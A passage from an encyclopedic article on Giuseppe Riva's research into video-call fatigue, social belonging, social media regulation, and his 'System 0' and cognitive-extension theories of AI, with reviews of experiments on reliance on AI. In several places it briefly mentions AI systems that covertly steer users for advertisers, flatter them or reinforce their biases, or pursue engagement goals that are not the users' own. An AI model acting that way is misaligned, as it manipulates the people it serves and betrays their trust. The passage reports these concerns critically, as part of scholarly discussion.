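The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Neuroscientists have good evidence that cells of this kind exist, and many people find video calls tiring, but the link between the two is Riva's inference. Testing it directly would require recording from individual cells deep in the brain during a meeting, which is possible only in a few patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. *Videoconference fatigue from a neurophysiological perspective*, a 2023 study, found signs of fatigue in the brain and heart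 after a 50-minute lecture by video, but sitting still and staring at a screen could be enough to cause them. A more practical test would compare what people remember a month after meetings held in person, by video and in VR. If Riva is right, they should remember the video meetings worst and confuse them with one another most.

The evidence about the third feature, working together, is somewhat better. Hyperscanning records two people's brains at once, so researchers can measure how closely their activity rises and falls together. In *SyncWork*, Cialdini, Di Lernia and Riva (2023) announced a plan to compare this synchrony in remote and face-to-face work. *Investigating face processing in online interactions via UK–US hyperscanning using fNIRS* (2026) discusses three similar comparisons by other groups. Two found no difference in individual brain activity between video and in-person contact,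 while the third found more activity in one region when people looked at a real face. However, two of the three found stronger synchrony between people who met in person. It isn't clear what this means for an office. Synchrony may help people cooperate, or it may only show that they are seeing and hearing the same things at the same moment, without the delays of a video call.

### The "sense of we"

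Riva had been explaining digital life to Italian readers for years. His textbook on the psychology of new media, *Psicologia dei nuovi media*, reached a third edition. He also wrote shorter books on subjects that worried parents and teachers at the time: *I social network* (2010), *Nativi digitali* (2014) on children who grow up with digital media, *Selfie* (2016) on narcissism and identity, and *Fake news* (2018).

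*Io, noi, loro* ("I, we, they"), which Il Mulino published in January 2025, extends Riva's argument from places to communities. Its main concept is the "sense of we", a shared feeling of belonging. Riva and colleagues (2023) had earlier distinguished "we", a group in which a person includes both themselves and others, from "they", people set against the self. In the Humane Technology Lab's *I, We, They* (2025), Riva calls the sense of we a basic human need with roots in biology, and claims that constant connection can erode it and increase loneliness.

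On this view, how long a teenager spends online matters less than how it affects the rest of their life. The bookshop Libreria Coletti summarises the thesis of *Io, noi, loro* as a claim that social media aren't bad for young people in themselves, but become harmful when AI and platforms' techniques for holding attention make people less able to take part in communities offline. Two girls might each spend three hours a day on the same app, one arranging football practice and the other scrolling alone. Riva's theory predicts that the second is at greater risk, and a study that measured only hours would not detect the difference.

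His remedies are to teach people to use technology critically, create spaces that combine digital and physical contact, and promote respect online. In *How 'we-mode' built civilization, and why it's at risk*, a February 2025 newspaper article, he also asked designers to support social experiences that involve the body. The biological part of his case has the same weakness as his account of video meetings. Evidence that people's brains synchronise more face to face doesn't show that years of social media use reduce their ability to belong to a group. To show that, researchers would have to measure the same people's sense of "we" over several years.

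### Social media and regulation

In interviews, Riva criticizes social media but is seldom hostile to technology. On the Italian television programme ConverseRai, he said that young people have more relationships than any earlier generation but are lonelier. According to the Humane Technology Lab's *Psychotechnologies for well-being*, he suggested looking for ways to use technology for improvement instead of dwelling on its drawbacks.

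He was harsher in January 2024, after the death of Giovanna Pedretti, a restaurant owner. Social media users had first praised her reply to a customer's review, then accused her of inventing the review. Riva said that people online "triumph and fall in just 72 hours", according to the Humane Technology Lab's *The interview with Prof. Riva on La Repubblica* (2024). He blamed the race for followers and the absence of the physical signals that show how another person feels, and he criticised the lack of regulation and ethics online.

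European regulators have since begun to act on Riva's concern about the techniques platforms use to hold attention. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, report that in February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. This was the Commission's first enforcement action against the design of a platform itself. HTLab's news page featured Riva's comments on the EU's measures against addictive design and announced a new book by him. The measures address part of the problem he describes in *Io, noi, loro*, but a less addictive app would not by itself give a lonely teenager a group to belong to.

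Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from design. Marco Gui, a media sociologist at Milano-Bicocca, told Il Sole 24 Ore's *Social media* that the addictive features of social networks are exactly what harms young people. *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* (Mbioh, 2025) argues that EU policy puts too much blame on features like autoplay and endless scrolling, and too little on the personal and social problems that lead people to use platforms compulsively. This also challenges Riva. If teenagers turn to social media because they are already lonely, a weak sense of we may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

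Riva has acknowledged that studies find only small or inconsistent causal effects of social media on mental health, but this doesn't rule out regulation. In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2026), Mariya Stoilova of the London School of Economics, whose work shows how hard it is to prove that technology causes harm, still recommends strongly enforcing existing rules and making platforms design their services around children's rights. Mbioh would also keep proportionate limits on design, such as a "right not to be disturbed", but combine them with earlier help for people at risk. Studies that follow children from before they get their first account could show how often loneliness precedes social media use.

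## Riva's work on artificial intelligence since 2024

Riva started thinking about AI's role in human thought while he and a colleague were looking for dinner in Los Angeles. According to *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?* in Communications of the ACM, both opened Google Maps, and he noticed that it suggested quite different restaurants on each phone. The app had tailored each map to its owner's past behaviour, narrowing the options before either of them began to choose.

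### System 0

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and people use it to recognise a face or drive a familiar route. System 2 is slow and analytical, and people use it to solve an equation or plan a trip. Riva and four co-authors proposed adding AI as a "system 0" in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, a two-page article in Nature Human Behaviour (Chiriatti, Ganapini et al., 2024). They argue that AI now selects and arranges much of the information people receive, and so shapes both their intuitions and their reasoning. They chose zero because this layer lies underneath the other two.

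In the Los Angeles example, System 0 works first. The app uses the person's location, past searches and earlier visits to pick a few dozen restaurants out of thousands. System 1 then reacts to what is on the screen, perhaps a photograph of delicious-looking noodles. System 2 compares prices, reads some reviews and checks whether the place is within walking distance. Both may work well, but the person can't use either to consider the excellent taco stand around the corner that the app left out. They can find it by scrolling further or asking a local, but only if they realize something is missing.

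Riva and Chiriatti use the term "cognitive shadow" for the record such systems keep of a person's past choices. An app that stores hundreds of someone's dinner choices may detect patterns in their tastes that they have missed, which makes its suggestions useful but hard to question. Riva told Communications of the ACM that AI agents could search far more options than people have time for, and could avoid tricks such as pushing certain results up a list. But he fears that AI companies will take money from advertisers to steer users without telling them.

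According to SciTechDaily's *AI's Next Frontier*, System 0 processes information without giving it intrinsic meaning. An app can detect that people who click on candlelit photographs also click on wine bars, but on this view it has no concept of a romantic evening. People have to supply the meaning, so Riva and Ubiali want them to keep questioning what AI gives them.

### Psychomatics and the limits of language models

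Riva had made the case for this view a few months earlier in *Psychomatics* (2024), which he wrote with Mantovani, Wiederhold, Marchetti and Gaggioli. The paper compares how people and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire and use information. Its title combines "psychology" and "informatics".

Riva and his colleagues start from the difference between syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, and semantics, what the symbols refer to. Someone can replace "x + x" with "2x" by recognising the shapes, without knowing what x stands for, and the result will be correct whatever x is. They think language models do something similar on a huge scale. They borrow the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a word gets its value from its relations to other words, as "tree" does by contrast with "bush". A model that learns enough of these relations can produce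 sensible sentences about trees without having seen one.

To explain how, they point to attention, the calculation a model uses to determine how relevant each word is to the others. They compare self-attention, which works within one text, to the way words combine in a sentence, and cross-attention, which links two texts, to looser associations such as the one between "apple" and "red". The comparison is weak, because GPT-3 and many similar models use only self-attention and still associate apples with red.

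People, by contrast, also get meaning from what they perceive, feel and imagine. The paper gives the example of a model whose training data put the cat on the floor 60% of the time and on the mat 10% of the time. Asked where the cat is, the model will probably answer "on the floor" even if the cat is on the mat, whereas a person can look to see where it is.

Several of the limits described in the paper no longer apply to the best systems. Riva and his colleagues wrote that language models can't use outside information to check their claims after training, although they also noted that connecting models to external sources reduces errors. As of late 2026, AI agents routinely search the web, run programs and test their own results, and an agent with a camera could check a claim about where a cat is. The paper also described models as poor at linking a general aim, such as cooking lasagne, to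 the steps it requires, unless they had seen many examples. Agents now break large software tasks into steps and work on them for hours.

The claim that language models can't generate new meanings also looks weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Riva and Chiriatti's similar claim that AI struggles with causes is out of date too, at least for practical purposes. An agent that fixes a program has to guess what causes the fault, change it and see whether the fault disappears. The paper denies that AI has conscious intentions or feelings, and none of this evidence shows otherwise. But the evidence does mean that "AI only matches patterns" is no longer a good guide to which tasks people must do themselves.

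### AI as a cognitive extension

If AI does part of a person's thinking, it might count as part of their mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this argument about a notebook in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts it without checking. They concluded that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people.

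Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *System 0*, apply this "extended mind" idea to AI. They use criteria from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who treats integration as a matter of degree. A tool is more fully part of someone's thinking to the extent that:

- information flows in both directions between them
- the tool is reliable and available over a long period
- the person trusts it
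- it is "transparent", meaning easy to use and understand
- it adapts to the individual
- it changes how they think.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month would score low, while someone whose AI assistant drafts their emails, remembers their appointments and learns their style would score high. Chiriatti and his colleagues conclude that AI can meet the main conditions. By "transparent" they mean effortless to use, which is compatible with Riva's complaint elsewhere that AI is opaque, since a person may use an assistant easily without knowing why it recommends what it does.

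Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI system may tell users what they want to hear and reinforce their biases. The researchers therefore propose seven ways of designing or using AI, including having it challenge the user's views, dividing work according to what people and machines each do best, and gradually reducing help as the user improves.

### Comfort and growth

Riva developed the last of these proposals in *The Architecture of Cognitive Amplification*, which starts from what he calls the "comfort-growth paradox". People like AI that is agreeable and saves them effort, but they need some difficulty to learn. An assistant that removes every difficulty may therefore please its users but hinder their learning.

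Riva's proposed solution is "enhanced cognitive scaffolding". In education, scaffolding is temporary support that helps learners do what they can't yet do alone. Riva draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on this kind of help. The AI would reduce its support as the user improves, adapt it to the individual and keep the user's mental effort at a useful level. A student learning statistics might first get a full worked example, then hints, and finally only a check of her answer.

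In a 2026 paper, Riva and Pedreschi add that AI should switch between two modes. In "predictability mode" it makes things easy and builds trust, and in "growth mode" it introduces challenges. Too much comfort leads to inertia, and too much challenge may drive the user away. Knowing when to switch is the difficult part, and they call their proposal "non-operational", so it doesn't yet give developers a rule they can program.

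La Rocca, Longoni and colleagues (2026) propose a Comfort Growth Index and a Confidence Quotient in *GRAIT-Growth Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a three-page article with Riva as last author. The index is derived from a model of learning, and the quotient is meant to measure how ready a person is to face uncertainty. The team plans to validate both later.

In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) turns from individual users to society. He compares search engines, recommendation systems and language models to roads and power grids, which people notice mainly when they fail. The comparison suggests an experiment in which researchers would let people get used to AI that filters and ranks their information in the background, then take it away and see how their attention, strategies and performance change.

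The experiment would need to compare regular AI users with similar people who had never used it, because people who lose a familiar tool usually slow down at first, even if they have lost no ability. If the regular users did worse than the others without AI, and were still worse weeks later, that would be much better evidence that AI had weakened their thinking.

None of these works reports new experimental data. *Psychomatics* and the System 0 articles are theoretical, and the scaffolding paper relies on research by others. Riva illustrates the idea of AI as infrastructure with fictional characters, whose stories explain the hypothesis well but aren't evidence for it. In one, a woman named Sarah realises during a presentation that she hasn't completed a complex thought unaided for a long time.

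Several of the papers also appeared in publications that Riva helps edit. *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* published the GRAIT article and the 2025 System 0 article, which the journal's editor-in-chief, Wiederhold, co-wrote. In July 2025 it also published *Humane Artificial Intelligence: Psychological, Social, and Ethical Dimensions*, an editorial that Riva wrote from the Humane Technology Lab with Wiederhold and Cipresso. The yearbook he edits with Wiederhold carried an earlier paper on the comfort-growth paradox. The public records of these papers don't show who reviewed or edited them. Riva has also published this work elsewhere, with the original System 0 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the scaffolding paper in *Cognitive Systems Research* and the paper with Pedreschi in *ACM AI Letters*.

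### Experiments on relying on AI

Riva and Ubiali warn that people who passively accept AI's answers may lose the ability to think for themselves. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested parts of this claim in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant, which they had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In *Before You Think* (2026), Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues describe these results as showing that most people who consulted the AI adopted its wrong answers too, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

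Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) points out in an article on the research that deferring to AI can be rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. The experiments also show what people do while AI is available, whereas Riva's prediction is about their abilities afterwards.

A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, comes closer to testing that. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. But in a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students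 who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

This is good evidence for Riva's warning, at least over a short period, but weaker evidence for scaffolding. Hints helped during practice and largely prevented the harm, but they didn't produce better exam results than books and notes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reach a similar conclusion about the harm. They consider current AI systems short-sighted, unlike a good mentor, who cares about the other person's growth.

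*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested scaffolding in essay writing. The scaffold led people to report breaking the task into smaller steps more often, by about 0.75 points on the rating scale. But they also rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful, felt less in control, and reported 0.94 points more mental burden from managing it. The difference in mental burden largely disappeared in a later task without the scaffold. These results fit the comfort-growth paradox well. If users dislike help that makes them think, companies competing for users have a reason to leave it out.

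Università Cattolica's *AI and Human Cognitive Processes* describes another remedy that Riva favours, interfaces that show how certain an AI system's answer is. Researchers could easily test this with Shaw and Nave's method by checking whether people reject more wrong answers when the interface shows that an answer is uncertain.

Most of these studies cover only a few tasks or a few weeks, so they can't yet show whether ten years of using AI makes an adult worse at reasoning, or whether people lose some skills and gain others. Julian Jara-Ettinger, a psychologist and computer scientist at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that people have raised the same fear about earlier technologies and "it hasn't quite happened". That is a reason for caution, although earlier technologies couldn't write a whole essay for their users.

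### Is System 0 a system?

Some researchers doubt that System 0 belongs beside Systems 1 and 2. Jara-Ettinger suggests asking what would happen without it. A person without System 2 would have a fundamentally different kind of mind, but he doubts that people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from people who do. Riva could answer that System 0 also includes search engines and recommendation systems, which are much harder to avoid. But a concept broad enough to cover both a map and a chatbot may not predict much about either.

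The Yale philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson finds the idea interesting but would prefer a name like "System Beta", to make clear that the processing happens outside human cognition. He also notes that the extended mind theory has had little effect on how cognitive scientists work. Elizabeth Churchill, who studies how people interact with computers, likes the name because AI comes before fast and slow thinking. She compares AI's influence to that of hunger or pain. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), by another group, uses "System 0" differently, for bodily processes that come before thought.

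The numbering is also misleading because Systems 1 and 2 are distinguished by how they work, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate, while Riva and his colleagues define System 0 mainly by what it is made of and when it acts. They have also been inconsistent about where it is. In his paper on infrastructure, Riva places it "outside the individual mind", while Ganapini and colleagues, with Riva as a co-author, argue that it can become part of the mind. Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, accepts that the framework reveals something important but thinks it needs to specify AI's role more clearly.

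Ganapini and her colleagues argue that System 0 is more than a new name for cognitive offloading, the use of outside aids to save mental effort. A calculator leaves the user in charge of the goal, while AI may bring in goals that aren't the user's, such as keeping people engaged. They call this "cognitive colonization" when four conditions are met: the AI has become part of how someone thinks, outsiders set its aims, the person can't see those aims, and the person would reject its influence if they reflected on it.

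This part of the theory separates useful dependence from harmful dependence. Two people might rely equally on their news assistants, but one assistant selects what its user has asked to understand, while the other selects whatever keeps its user reading. Only the second case would be a candidate for colonization. The paper acknowledges that this is still a theoretical construct.

Their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite a study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which people who made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI repeated its errors after the researchers took the AI away. But people also repeat the errors of a biased human teacher, and nobody concludes that the teacher has become part of their mind. They also cite the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people don't feel that they own a text AI wrote but still name themselves as its author. If the AI's words had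 become part of their thinking, they should feel that they own the text.

Ganapini and her colleagues make a similar criticism of Shaw and Nave, who call AI "System 3". They argue that people also defer to confident doctors, so a difference of degree doesn't justify a new system. The same argument applies to System 0. A husband who knows his wife's tastes and suggests three restaurants also filters her options in advance and learns from her reactions. AI does this for far more decisions and may serve a company's interests. These differences matter a great deal, but researchers could study them without adding another system to the mind.

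### Alignment, governance and catastrophic risk

Riva bases his proposals on governance on the comparison with infrastructure. He argues that governments regulate power and water because everyone depends on them, and should treat the systems that shape people's thinking the same way. Governments would oversee the underlying systems instead of regulating one application at a time, and would require common standards for transparency, access and compatibility. He doesn't say which legal duties companies would have or how a regulator would measure a system's effect on thinking. He and his colleagues have also called for accountability and better digital education.

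Riva has written about AI alignment, though mostly in an unusual sense. Alignment researchers generally ask whether an AI system does what its developers or users intend. *Psychomatics* briefly mentions alignment in this sense, as safeguards that stop models from answering questions such as how to make a bomb. *Before You Think* uses "misalignment" to mean that AI influences people in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. By that definition, a shopping assistant that gets users to spend more could be misaligned even if it does exactly what its company wants. The paper argues that neither critical thinking nor reform of the information environment would be enough on its own to deal with colonization, but it doesn't propose a specific alternative.

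*Psychomatics*, *Before You Think* and the infrastructure paper are about how AI affects thinking. They don't discuss whether AI could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe, so they don't show whether Riva considers those risks likely.
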